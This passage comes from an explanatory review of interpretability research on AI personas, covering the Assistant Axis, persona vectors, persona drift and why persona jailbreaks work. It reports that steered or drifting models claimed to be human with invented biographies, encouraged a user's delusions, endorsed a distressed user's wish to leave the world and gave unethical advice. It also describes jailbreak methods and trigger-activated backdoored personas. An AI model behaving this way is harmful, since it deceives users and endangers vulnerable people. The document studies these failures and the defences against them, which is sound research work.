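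To make sense of so many dimensions, the researchers used principal component analysis. This method finds the line along which the points are most spread out, then the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. Suppose each character had only two numbers, measured from the average character, with the consultant at (5, 10), the reviewer at (11, 2), the ghost at (−5, −10) and the trickster at (−11, −2). The main component is the direction (0.8, 0.6). Using the same scoring method as for the cruelty direction earlier, the consultant and the reviewer each score 10 along it, and the ghost and the trickster each score −10. On the next component, (−0.6, 0.8), the consultant and the trickster each score 5, and the other two each score −5. The squared scores add up to 400 on the main component and 100 on the other, so the main one accounts for 80% of the spread.

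The method uses no information about which characters are alike, so researchers have to work out what a component means by looking at the characters at each end.

In the real maps, only 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama accounted for 70% of the variation between characters. The main component ran from consultants, reviewers, evaluators and analysts at one end to ghosts, tricksters and bards at the other. Activations can't be compared directly across models, so Lu and colleagues compared how strongly each role lined up with this component in each model. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Later components were less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings such as hives and swarms to individuals such as teenagers, while in Gemma it ran from informal characters to systematic ones.

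The average of a model's own answers was almost at the consultants' end of the main component, 0.03 away on a scale where the most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1. On the other components checked, the average was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, so the Assistant was extreme only on the main component.

The map depends on which characters go into it. A list full of office workers and supernatural beings tends to produce a line separating them. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles. The main component then had traits like calm and methodical at one end and flippant and mercurial at the other, which again looks like a contrast between the Assistant and everyone else. Claude helped write both lists, though. The map's components also explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations when the models answered questions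 from real chats.

### The Assistant Axis

Principal component analysis might not put the Assistant at the end of the main component in every model. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the direction they wanted directly, as a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = (average activation for the model's own answers) − (average over all the characters it fully played)

At the middle layer, this direction had a similarity above 0.71 to the main component in all three models, whereas two random directions in so large a space nearly always have a similarity close to 0. A model with a high score along the axis is close to its usual Assistant, and one with a low score is more like the average of its other characters. In Qwen, traits associated with the Assistant end included transparent and grounded, while those associated with the other end included enigmatic and subversive.

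The axis seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues fed role-play answers written by the chat version of Gemma into the base version and built a new map from the base version's activations. Its main component was almost the same as the chat version's (similarity 0.93), and each role's average was nearly identical in the two versions (above 0.99). This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in the same way when it reads the chat model's text, but not that the axis affects what the base model writes.

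To test that, they took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, used it to steer the base versions, and had these complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more therapists, consultants and other helping professionals, and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. Self-descriptions more often included words like "friendly" and "kind". Anthropic suggests that the Assistant may have inherited properties from these human characters. If so, the base models already had a distinction between helpful professionals and other people, and post-training added associations to it, such as being an AI.

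### Steering along the axis

To test whether the Assistant Axis has a causal role, Lu and colleagues used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, in which the models normally still describe themselves as AI. They then steered the models away from the Assistant and asked questions like "What is your name?"

Steering made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen tended to claim to be human. When playing an economist, it answered that Alibaba had developed it in China, but after steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, steered Qwen called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama was about evenly split between human and nonhuman ones. The models invented these personal details, which were not in the prompts, to fit their new identities.

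Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical voice. Qwen, playing a debugger, called itself C-17 and prayed to the god of the code, and Gemma, playing a judge, said it was a gavel. The far end of the axis may represent this kind of voice, since averaging hundreds of ghosts, bards, hermits and prophets could well produce a theatrical speaker. But very strong steering also damages a model's text, so these extreme results are weaker evidence about the model's normal characters than the invented biographies are.

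Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers to the 1,100 persona jailbreaks. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama, playing an environmental extremist, suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. Steering away from the Assistant made the jailbreaks only slightly more successful, but they were already succeeding most of the time.

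The redirected answers weren't always good. When Qwen was playing a hacker and was asked how to avoid detection, it recommended multi-factor authentication. When it was playing a human trafficker and was asked how it chose victims, it gave advice on recruiting staff but still mentioned identifying people who might be vulnerable. Some of the improvement may therefore come from blander answers that miss the point of the question.

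Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the steering test on Qwen 3 32B with a well-known persona prompt and 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. They counted only answers that gave clear and useful help with the request. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the share of such answers from 51.1% to 22.9%, while steering away from it raised the share to 57.7%. This supports the earlier result with different questions and a stricter measure.

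Yoo and colleagues also extracted the axis separately in 31 languages, using a smaller sample of 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis was almost identical to the published one (0.964), so the method doesn't need all 275 roles. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Random variation explains little of this, because two separate runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886. Languages with less web text generally had axes less similar to the English one. Chinese was an exception, at only 0.621 despite being common online.

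Qwen's ordinary answers in languages with little web text also scored lower on the English axis, as if the model started closer to its other characters. Yoo and colleagues point out that this would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks work better in such languages. But when they asked the model to play a role, it took the role on fully in only 38% of answers in these languages, compared with 82% in the languages with the most web text. A weaker hold on the Assistant should have made role play easier, not harder. The low scores may partly mean that the English axis is a poor measure of the Assistant in Swahili. (An AI model translated all the prompts and questions, and nobody checked the translations.)

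### Angels and demons

If leaving the Assistant makes harm more likely, a model's position on the axis should help predict whether it will respond harmfully to a later question. In their two-turn experiment, Lu and colleagues asked an unrelated question and then a harmful one, and recorded the model's position during the first answer. They combined the 275 roles with 10 opening questions to make 2,750 openings, and followed each with 440 different harmful questions, for a total of over a million conversations.

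The further the model was from the Assistant in its first answer, the more often its second answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, which, when squared, means that position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The first question was unrelated to the harmful one, so the measured position couldn't simply reflect harmful text the model had already written. Models close to the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

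Most of the variation has other causes, and the role itself is an obvious one. Angel and demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its default character, not how malicious it is, because the researchers built it with the Assistant at one end and an average of hundreds of characters, including saints, fools and murderers, at the other. Moving away from the Assistant therefore makes the model more like some other character without determining which one.

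A low score is therefore a poor warning sign on its own, because a harmless request for a pirate story would also produce one. A high score is more informative, at least in these models and for this kind of attack. Lu and colleagues interpret distance from the Assistant as making harmful traits possible, and the rest of the prompt presumably helps determine whether they appear.

Other directions do separate good characters from bad ones. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built maps from deceptive and sycophantic characters and their harmless counterparts, rather than from a general set of characters. The main components separated the two groups cleanly. Simple classifiers using these components also detected harmful behaviour in new datasets better than classifiers trained on raw activations. Two characters equally far from the Assistant,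 such as an angel and a demon, could still be far apart on such a map.

The Assistant Axis doesn't measure willingness to comply either. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracted a direction for a compliant character from activations at the end of the prompt. The paper treats this direction as distinct from the Assistant Axis and from the direction researchers use to control refusals, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A model could therefore become more compliant while staying fairly close to the Assistant.

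### Drift without an attacker

A model can also move away from the Assistant when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, emotional support and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they invented five users with 20 topics each and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models had no system prompt and weren't told to play a role.

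The models stayed close to the Assistant persona throughout coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and those about the model's own nature. The researchers call this movement persona drift. It happened with all three models, whichever of three AI models played the user.

To see which messages led to the shift, researchers used a separate model to turn about 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. These numbers alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). Replies tended to be near the Assistant end after users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. They tended to be further away after users disclosed distress, demanded to know what the model's experiences felt like or complained that it was hiding behind its training.

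The same numbers barely predicted how far the model moved from one reply to the next (R² 0.10). That movement also depends on the model's previous position, which the latest message doesn't directly show. The model's position therefore seems to depend mainly on what the user has just said, and less on how far it had already drifted. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the character weakens gradually, but it doesn't rule that out, because messages in one conversation resemble each other and the latest one also carries information about the earlier ones. Researchers could separate the two explanations by ending different conversations with the same message and comparing the replies.

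Some of the gap between therapy and coding in the drift test may also be due to subject and tone. In the role map, every character answered the same questions, which removed most of the effect of the subject. The drift test had no such control, and a comforting reply differs from a page of code in many ways besides who is speaking.

Individual conversations give better evidence that something about the character changes too. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new theory of AI sentience. At first Qwen hedged about whether it was conscious. As its score fell, it began to encourage the user, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried, and called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama gradually presented itself as a distressed user's special companion, then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The researchers replayed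 these conversations with activation capping, a defence that keeps the activations from falling too far along the axis, and the models hedged or encouraged the user to seek other people's support. The axis therefore had some causal role in the harmful replies, though the researchers picked out these few conversations and the users were simulated.

A model can also return to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, and its score dropped as it began to give unethical advice. Asking the character about its background lowered the score further, while asking for ordinary explanations raised it. After enough of these ordinary requests, the score returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen then refused a request about fake passports in half of repeated trials, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. This counts against the conjecture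 that a model stays in a harmful character once that character has appeared. It also suggests that each ordinary, helpful answer is more evidence that the Assistant is speaking, as the mixture account predicts.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied real coding sessions in *ContextEcho*, and their results seem to conflict with the finding that coding keeps models near the Assistant. They copied one session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points and asked 23 models an unrelated question at the end of each copy, such as which programming language they liked best. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might choose Python. The researchers compared these answers with the same models' answers after meaningless filler text of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely the manner matched the usual assistant's, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the coding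 session than after the filler.

Choosing Python is harmless, and other details make the result look less like a gradual loss of character. In a larger set of 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and later declined slightly. Text from an unrelated session caused about as large a shift as the real history did. Five AI judges disagreed on whether the average shift in those sessions was up or down, although simple counts of words and phrases in the main session also showed a change. Newer models varied widely in tests added in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

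Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the shift in Qwen 3 32B by steering it back along the Assistant Axis. The activations moved back towards the Assistant, but the model's manner was judged slightly worse than before. They tested only one layer and a few steering strengths, so this doesn't undermine the results for jailbreaks. But it shows that a model can score as the Assistant on the axis without sounding like it. The two studies may not disagree about coding, since Lu's group measured position along one direction and Ding's group measured how the models talked.

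### Persona vectors

For jailbreaks, it would be more useful to know whether a model is becoming malicious than whether it is becoming somebody else. Chen and colleagues introduced a way to measure this in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for one named trait, such as evil, sycophancy or rudeness. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* lays out the method, which for evil works like this:

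1. Write pairs of instructions, with one telling the model to be evil and the other telling it to be harmless.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both instructions.
3. Have another AI model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and discard the failures.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers in each group, and subtract the harmless average from the evil one.

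Like the Assistant Axis, the result is a difference of means, but both ends have a definite meaning, so an angel and a demon should score very differently on it. The method also needs far less preparation than the search that found the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, because researchers only have to describe the trait. However, they can only find traits they think to look for.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found a usable evil vector in Olmo 3 after 0.22% of pre-training. The vector may have formed earlier, when the model couldn't yet write coherently enough for the researchers to extract one. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers instead gave the model a description of a man called Alex who wants to cause harm, and had it continue a scene in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. The earliest vectors still steered the finished chat model, although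 their similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3. Quite different directions can therefore produce the same trait, so a vector that steers a model towards evil isn't necessarily its only evil direction. Different ways of drawing out the trait also brought out different sides of it.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an evil vector to examine persona jailbreaks. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on malicious answers to ordinary questions. Before fine-tuning, a persona prompt got usable harmful instructions from the models at most 1% of the time. Afterward, it worked 76% of the time on Llama and 81% on Qwen. In the fine-tuned Qwen, answers to successful jailbreaks scored high on the evil vector, while answers to direct harmful requests that failed stayed near the baseline.

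They also trained a version with a dormant harmful persona, using 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a trigger phrase and 500 good answers to the same questions without it. Its evil score rose sharply when the trigger was present and stayed near normal otherwise.

This evidence fits the idea that a prompt activates a harmful persona. But Su and colleagues averaged the activations over the answers themselves and compared harmful answers with those from failed attempts, so a harmful answer might well score higher on an evil direction because of what it contains, whether or not a change of character produced it. A better comparison would match harmful answers to the same request with and without a persona prompt. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational, and it comes from models they had deliberately trained to be evil.

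Predicting a harmful answer would require an earlier reading. By the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the whole request but hasn't written anything, so a high evil score there could serve as a warning. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* took its direction for a compliant character from this position, which suggests that some relevant information is already present. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used persona vectors from a small Llama model in an interface meant to help people anticipate a chatbot's behaviour.

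A warning of this kind would probably work best when the prompt openly asks for a villain, since the vector comes from such instructions. Less obviously villainous persona prompts, such as one that makes the model act drunk, might raise the evil score very little. In Lu's two-turn experiment, position on the Assistant Axis during a harmless first answer explained about a fifth of the variation in later harm. A reading that also distinguished angels from demons should do better. Developers can also use the same vectors during fine-tuning, in a method called preventative steering.

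### A worse cast or the wrong character

If a model gives more harmful answers after bad fine-tuning, there are two ways this could have happened. Its characters may all have become worse, which some researchers call persona corruption. Or the characters may be much as they were, but a harmful one now answers where the Assistant used to, which they call role miscasting. The chance of a harmful answer adds up the contributions of all the roles:

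P(harm | prompt) = Σ P(role | prompt) × P(harm | role)

Corruption raises the last term for every role, while miscasting changes how often each role appears. Suppose a model has only an Assistant and a villain:

| | Chance that the villain answers | Assistant's harmful answers | Villain's harmful answers | Harmful answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1% | 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
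| After persona corruption | 1% | 20% | 95% | 21% |
| After role miscasting | 23% | 0.1% | 90% | 21% |

A miscast model and a corrupted one give harmful answers at the same overall rate, so counting those answers can't distinguish them. The remedy might differ, because a miscast model still has a good Assistant that a developer could bring back, while a corrupted model must relearn how the Assistant should behave.

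In 2026, researchers looked for signs of corruption and miscasting by mapping the characters in several open models before and after the kind of fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. Nearly all the characters moved in roughly the same direction, as one would expect from corruption. But they also moved together in a model that stayed harmless after its fine-tuning, so shared movement alone doesn't prove corruption. The Assistant often moved further than the other characters, and within each model family, the more it had separated from them, the more misaligned the model was. The researchers took this as a sign of miscasting. Steering against the shared movement reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but not in Llama.

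These results are suggestive at best. Only the Qwen family had enough fine-tuned models for a meaningful statistical test. The researchers also had to tell the model to play each character to see how it behaves, and a model may behave differently when a character appears without such an instruction. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found a smaller number of dimensions, but in these maps the number increased in every fine-tuned model, including those that stayed aligned. The models and training methods differed, so both findings could be right, but neither pattern is yet a reliable sign that a model's cast of characters is damaged.

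A prompt can't retrain the characters, but it can still cause harm by bringing in another character or by getting the Assistant itself to behave badly, for instance by persuading it that a dangerous request is harmless. The model should move much farther along the Assistant Axis when another character takes over than when the Assistant has only been misled.

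## How much of jailbreaking a change of character explains

Several explanations of jailbreaks do without a change of character altogether, and they lead to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| Explanation | What the jailbreak changes | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Change of character | Who is speaking | The model's preferences and manner change along with its willingness to help |
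| Refusal switched off | Whether the model refuses | The model helps but otherwise stays the Assistant |
| Competing goals | Which part of its training wins | The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but helps anyway |
| Gaps in safety training | Whether safety training applies | Unfamiliar kinds of text work, whatever character they suggest |
| A different view of the user | Who seems to be asking | Dangerous requests look innocent to the model |

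### A switch for refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), they found such a direction in 13 open models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones while leaving their general abilities intact. Refusal may depend on more than one direction, since *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) cites later work that found several independent ones.

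A model can become willing to help with harm without a change of character, much like the model that Betley's group trained to stop refusing. A persona jailbreak might weaken refusal directly, or it might make the model take on a character who has no reason to refuse. The refusal direction would probably weaken in both cases, so its weakening doesn't show how persona jailbreaks work.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* tested how persona and refusal are related by steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a compliant character. The refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42% of the answers complied, and most of the rest were incoherent or otherwise degenerate. The compliant direction was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction (similarity −0.18), so steering probably did more than cancel refusal. The paper concludes that persona controls whether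 a model expresses a refusal it has already computed.

The compliant direction carries much of the effect. When the researchers removed it two layers after adding it, by which point their change had begun to spread, refusals returned to 85.9%, while removing a random direction at that layer left them at 1.6%. Removing the compliant direction at the layer where they had added it brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this is weaker evidence because it mostly undid their own change. But the compliant direction was almost unrelated to the Assistant Axis (0.10). That result favours the refusal switch over a change of character, at least for this kind of steering.

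Role-play attacks give some evidence that a change of character contributes to jailbreaking. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mainly studied models that don't use the transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots. Strengthening refusal only halved the success of a role-play attack, because the character in the prompt pulled the model back towards the harmful answer as it wrote. Suppressing the character alone left the attack working 79.5% of the time, but doing both cut this to 17.5%. If the attack had only switched off refusal, restoring refusal should have been enough. This may not apply to ordinary chatbots, because the character's direction inside the model opposed refusal in the other designs but was aligned with it in the transformers tested.

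Lu's steering experiments are better evidence about ordinary chatbots. Steering the models back towards the Assistant persona made their responses to persona jailbreaks less harmful but barely increased refusals, so something other than refusal must have changed.

### Competing goals and unfamiliar inputs

In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is that a chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make these goals conflict. The other is that pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

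Neither reason depends on a change of character, but a persona jailbreak could work for both reasons. A model that plays an assigned role is following an instruction, and a strange character's voice may be unlike anything in the safety training.

If competing goals are responsible, a jailbroken model should still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on four open models with role-play prompts set in professional work, such as historical analysis and military intelligence. Refusal rates were 41% to 99% for plain requests and at most about 10% with the role play. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how strongly the activations separated the two. A score of 1 means the separation was as strong as without role play. In three of the models, when the role play had removed a refusal, the score was 0.75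 to 0.80 over the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer began. When the model still refused, the score just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30.

The models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while the models read the request, but little of that distinction remained when they started to answer. Part of this result was guaranteed, because a token's activations draw only on the text up to that point, so nothing after the request could have changed the activations there. Text before the request could have changed them, but evidently didn't change them much.

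Either competing goals or a refusal switch would produce this result. It doesn't rule out a change of character, because a villain also knows that a poisoning is harmful. But it counts against the idea that these prompts work by making the request look harmless.

Chowdhury and colleagues also came close to measuring how much the character contributes. They divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions, and tried every combination. Adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful compliance by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the instructions, or the instructions to the scenario, raised it much more. The persona figure probably understates what a persona can do, since the other two parts had already removed many refusals, and the characters were respectable professionals, where a demon, for example, might have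 added more. Still, a role-play prompt can succeed mostly because of the situation it describes rather than the character.

The other reason, gaps in safety training, explains some results that the persona account doesn't. In Shetty's tests, the well-known scheming character never got a harmful answer, while the unfamiliar drunk character often did. Jailbreaks also tend to work better in languages with little web text, yet Yoo's group found that Qwen took on new roles less readily in those languages. If jailbreaks in those languages depended on a change of character, they should work less well.

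### Who seems to be asking

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, studied whether a model's refusals depend on how it perceives the user. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat 100 harmful requests, reworded to be less obvious, and it answered 39 of them. Telling it to answer made almost no difference (38), which is weak evidence against the competing-goals account. Describing the user as curious raised the number to 46, and describing them as a lawbreaker lowered it to 13. Describing them as altruistic or law-abiding didn't raise it. The researchers suspect that the model is more sceptical of claimed virtues than of admitted vices.

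Steering had a larger effect. The model answered 39 of the requests with no steering, 42 when the researchers steered it directly against refusal, and 53 when they steered it away from its representation of a selfish user.

To find out why, the researchers had the model explain what the user wanted. When steered away from selfishness, it gave charitable explanations. For example, it interpreted a request for misinformation about a current event as a thought experiment to encourage critical thinking. It was also more likely to call the user's motives good than when steered towards selfishness. A model like this may still be the Assistant but be mistaken about the user, as the chatbots were in GAO's secret test.

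But the direction for a selfish user was very similar to the one for refusal (0.88), so steering away from selfishness may have weakened refusal directly, with the charitable explanations as a side effect. Some of the similarity may come from the researchers building both directions from yes-or-no questions in the same format. The prompts avoid this problem, but their only clear gain was seven extra answers for the curious user.

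Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found that when Llama 2 and Vicuna gave safe answers, their early layers often still held harmful content, though the human raters who judged this content often disagreed. The finding supports the mildest meaning of "dormant", that harmful knowledge survives safety training. It also suggests that the safeguards act at particular layers instead of removing the knowledge, but it doesn't show that those layers contained a harmful character.

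### Strings that mean nothing

Near-gibberish strings found by automated search are the hardest case for the persona account. A jumble of punctuation and word fragments doesn't describe anyone, so it shouldn't make one character more likely than another. The refusal switch explains more directly why these strings work. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, Arditi's group found that the strings suppress the refusal direction and redirect the attention of parts of the network that contribute to it. They also push the model's activations further from their normal range. *Revisiting JBShield* measured a median distance of 7.1 for prompts containing such strings, compared with 2.7 for both harmless and plainly harmful prompts.

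Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still portraying the Assistant, but badly, as a drugged novelist might portray a character. The searches look for strings that make the answer begin as if the Assistant had agreed to help, and the most likely continuation of that beginning is more help.

This is reasonable, and the abnormal activations look more like a malfunction than a new character. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because behaviour that resembles a character counts in its favour and any other behaviour can be called a bug. Marks and colleagues similarly explain why a model good at mathematics may claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They give the example of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not have known better, and neither would count against their theory. The error would count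 against it only if the author had some other purpose, such as sending a coded message.

The theory's proponents say what would count against it, but such evidence would be hard to recognise in practice. Their explanation for gibberish strings is easier to test. If a string only damages the portrayal of the Assistant, the model should keep the Assistant's name, manner and opinions while giving the harmful answer, and features for villains should stay inactive. Wang's toxic persona feature was usually more active on persona jailbreaks than on other kinds. This is consistent with different jailbreaks working in different ways, but it doesn't test gibberish strings in particular.

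### Would the opposite result have fitted too?

When the persona selection model appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that its supporters could have explained much of the evidence equally well if it had come out the other way. For example, if training on insecure code hadn't made models malicious, supporters could have said that careless programmers write most insecure code, so the models had become more like them.

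Marks and colleagues replied that the code in the experiment didn't look merely careless. They estimated that about a sixth of the examples gave every user of a computer full access to a file, although nobody had asked for this. The reader answered that lazy programmers do this too and vastly outnumber malicious ones.

By Bayes' rule, the disputed prediction depends on how much more likely malicious programmers are than careless ones to write such code, which neither side had measured. Suppose careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to 1. If malicious programmers are three times as likely to write each example, ten examples multiply the odds of malice by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, bringing them to about 59 to 1 in favour. If both kinds of programmer are equally likely to write such code, the odds stay at 1 to 1,000 however many examples there are.

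Surprising predictions made in advance would be a fair test of the idea that jailbreaks change a model's character. Some existing results also support the idea, because it would have had more trouble explaining the opposite results. In one experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds made it answer as if it were living in the 19th century, including by saying that the United States had 38 states. Bigelow's equation for how examples and steering combine also predicted results at steering strengths that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, though this tests the closely related view that a model is a mixture of characters, rather than every claim about the Assistant.

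### Whether anything lies beneath the characters

Even when a jailbreak clearly changes the model's character, it remains an open question what in the model makes the change. Besides the hidden agent (the masked shoggoth) and the neutral engine (the operating system), Marks and colleagues describe a router, a simple mechanism that switches between characters and may serve a goal that none of them has. In their example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as a liar, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would also deceive users, even though neither character would be lying.

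Checking whether each character is honest would miss this kind of deception. A jailbreak might also affect only the router, causing it to select a different character without changing any of the characters.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* says this list of possibilities feels like free association. That criticism is partly fair, because the list is long enough that most observations fit several possibilities. For example, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document about making a biological weapon, outside the chat format. The model always changed the subject, even though there was no Assistant in the text to refuse. The model might be a shoggoth that has absorbed the Assistant's preferences, but it might equally be an operating system that lets the Assistant's traits leak into other text.

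Some of a model's refusal behavior may also be independent of any character. Post-training creates few new features (under 1% of the total in one study), and Marks and colleagues note that these often concern refusal. This fits the idea of a refusal switch better than the idea that post-training only selects a character who happens to refuse.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a common agent in the preferences of different characters. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000. They estimated how much each model preferred each task from these choices, and found a direction in the activations that predicted the preferences. They used prompts to create the characters, so this experiment is closer to a persona jailbreak than experiments that retrain a model.

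The researchers then compared harmful tasks with harmless versions on the same topics. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower along the preference direction when Gemma played the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it played an evil character. This reversal didn't appear with a control persona or in a separate model that only represented the text, so the words of the prompt alone probably don't explain it. If the evil prompt had only switched off refusal, the model would have become willing to do harmful tasks, but their scores should have stayed low. The reversal is therefore some of the clearest evidence that a prompt can change what the model's character prefers, although the experiment tested task preferences and not whether a jailbreak succeeded.

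The direction came from the Assistant's choices, but it also worked for other characters. The evil character's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15), but the direction still weakly predicted them (0.24). In Gemma, the researchers also steered towards one task in a pair and away from the other. Averaged over six characters, this moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to 95%. Steering the evil character along the same direction while it answered open-ended questions could make it more evil.

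This looks like a shared mechanism that different characters use for different preferences, which fits the operating-system picture well. We might expect a shoggoth to pull every character towards the same aims, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Their result is only weak evidence against a hidden agent, because such an agent might not care about most everyday tasks.

The personas' shared representation of preferences also has limits. On the larger Qwen model, steering along the direction had no comparable effect. The Assistant's preference direction also barely predicted the choices of a version fine-tuned into a sadist, and vice versa. Fine-tuning may create a more separate character than a prompt does, or larger models may represent their characters more separately. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), by Beckmann and Butlin, suggests that the Assistant and the evil persona each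 have dedicated mechanisms. They could have these and still represent preferences in a shared way.

### Is the evidence strong enough?

Much of the evidence for harmful personas comes from studies that describe models in human terms, as evil, deceptive or power-seeking. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many such studies make claims their evidence can't support. They distinguish evidence about what a model does, what inside the model causes that behaviour, and how it affects people or systems. A harmful response rate is evidence only of behaviour. Gupta and colleagues cite Arditi's work on refusal as a good example of evidence about causes.

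They also show how fragile some measurements of emergent misalignment are. When they re-scored the same answers with different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on unusual toilet-related themes, 4.52% did. Some of what researchers attribute to a villain may therefore be general damage from strange training data. (A supporter of the persona account could say that odd tastes suggest an odd character, which is another example of how easily it can absorb a result.)

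The critique weakens both comparisons between studies that used different judges and studies that report rates of a few percent. It weakens the main findings on emergent misalignment less. In Vetter's experiments, harmful advice produced far more misaligned answers than good advice on the same subjects, with the same scoring, and steering with random features had almost no effect.

The warning about simpler explanations matters more for jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues found that published classifiers meant to detect deception in a model's activations often raised false alarms when the model was being openly sarcastic, or was reciting or translating someone else's lie. Similarly, when a prompt describes a villain, the toxic persona feature may be responding to that description rather than to a change in the model's character.

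Gupta and colleagues consider several objections to their position. One is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, as it was when calls for more research delayed the regulation of tobacco. They agree that early evidence can justify monitoring and other precautions, but say researchers should still describe it as early. Another objection is that words like "deception" help people notice risks quickly. They would keep such words, as long as researchers define what each study is measuring.

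Steering a model towards the Assistant persona makes its answers to persona jailbreaks less harmful, which is arguably the best causal evidence on these jailbreaks. The missing experiment is to suppress the villain persona's features during a persona jailbreak without changing the model's refusal mechanism. Researchers could then repeat it on jailbreaks that use gibberish strings and on those in which users lie about who they are. If the persona account is right about which jailbreaks it explains, suppressing the villain persona should stop the persona jailbreaks and have little effect on the others.

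## Defences built in during training

Developers can defend against harmful personas during training by changing the text the model learns from, training the Assistant to refuse, or keeping later fine-tuning from bringing out a worse character. Researchers have tested most of these defences against bad training data, but only a few against jailbreaks.

| Defence | Effect on a harmful persona | What researchers tested it against |
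|---|---|---|
| Adding documents about well-behaved AIs | Strengthens the Assistant | Multiple-choice dilemmas, bad fine-tuning data |
| Filtering out dangerous knowledge | Leaves the persona but makes it less capable | Prompt attacks, hostile fine-tuning |
| Adding documents about the intended character midway | Strengthens the Assistant | Conflicting fine-tuning data |
| Refusal training | Makes harmful answers less likely | Jailbreaks, mostly of mixed kinds |
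| Character training | Strengthens the Assistant | Little public evidence on persona jailbreaks |
| Inoculation prompting | Keeps bad data from making the persona likelier | Bad fine-tuning data |
| Preventative steering | Keeps bad data from making the persona likelier | Bad fine-tuning data |
| Re-alignment with good examples | Makes the persona less likely again | Models that bad data had already misaligned |

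Nobody has shown that any of these defences removes a harmful persona completely. According to the mixture account, a somewhat longer prompt can bring back a persona that training has only made rare.

### Documents about good and bad AIs

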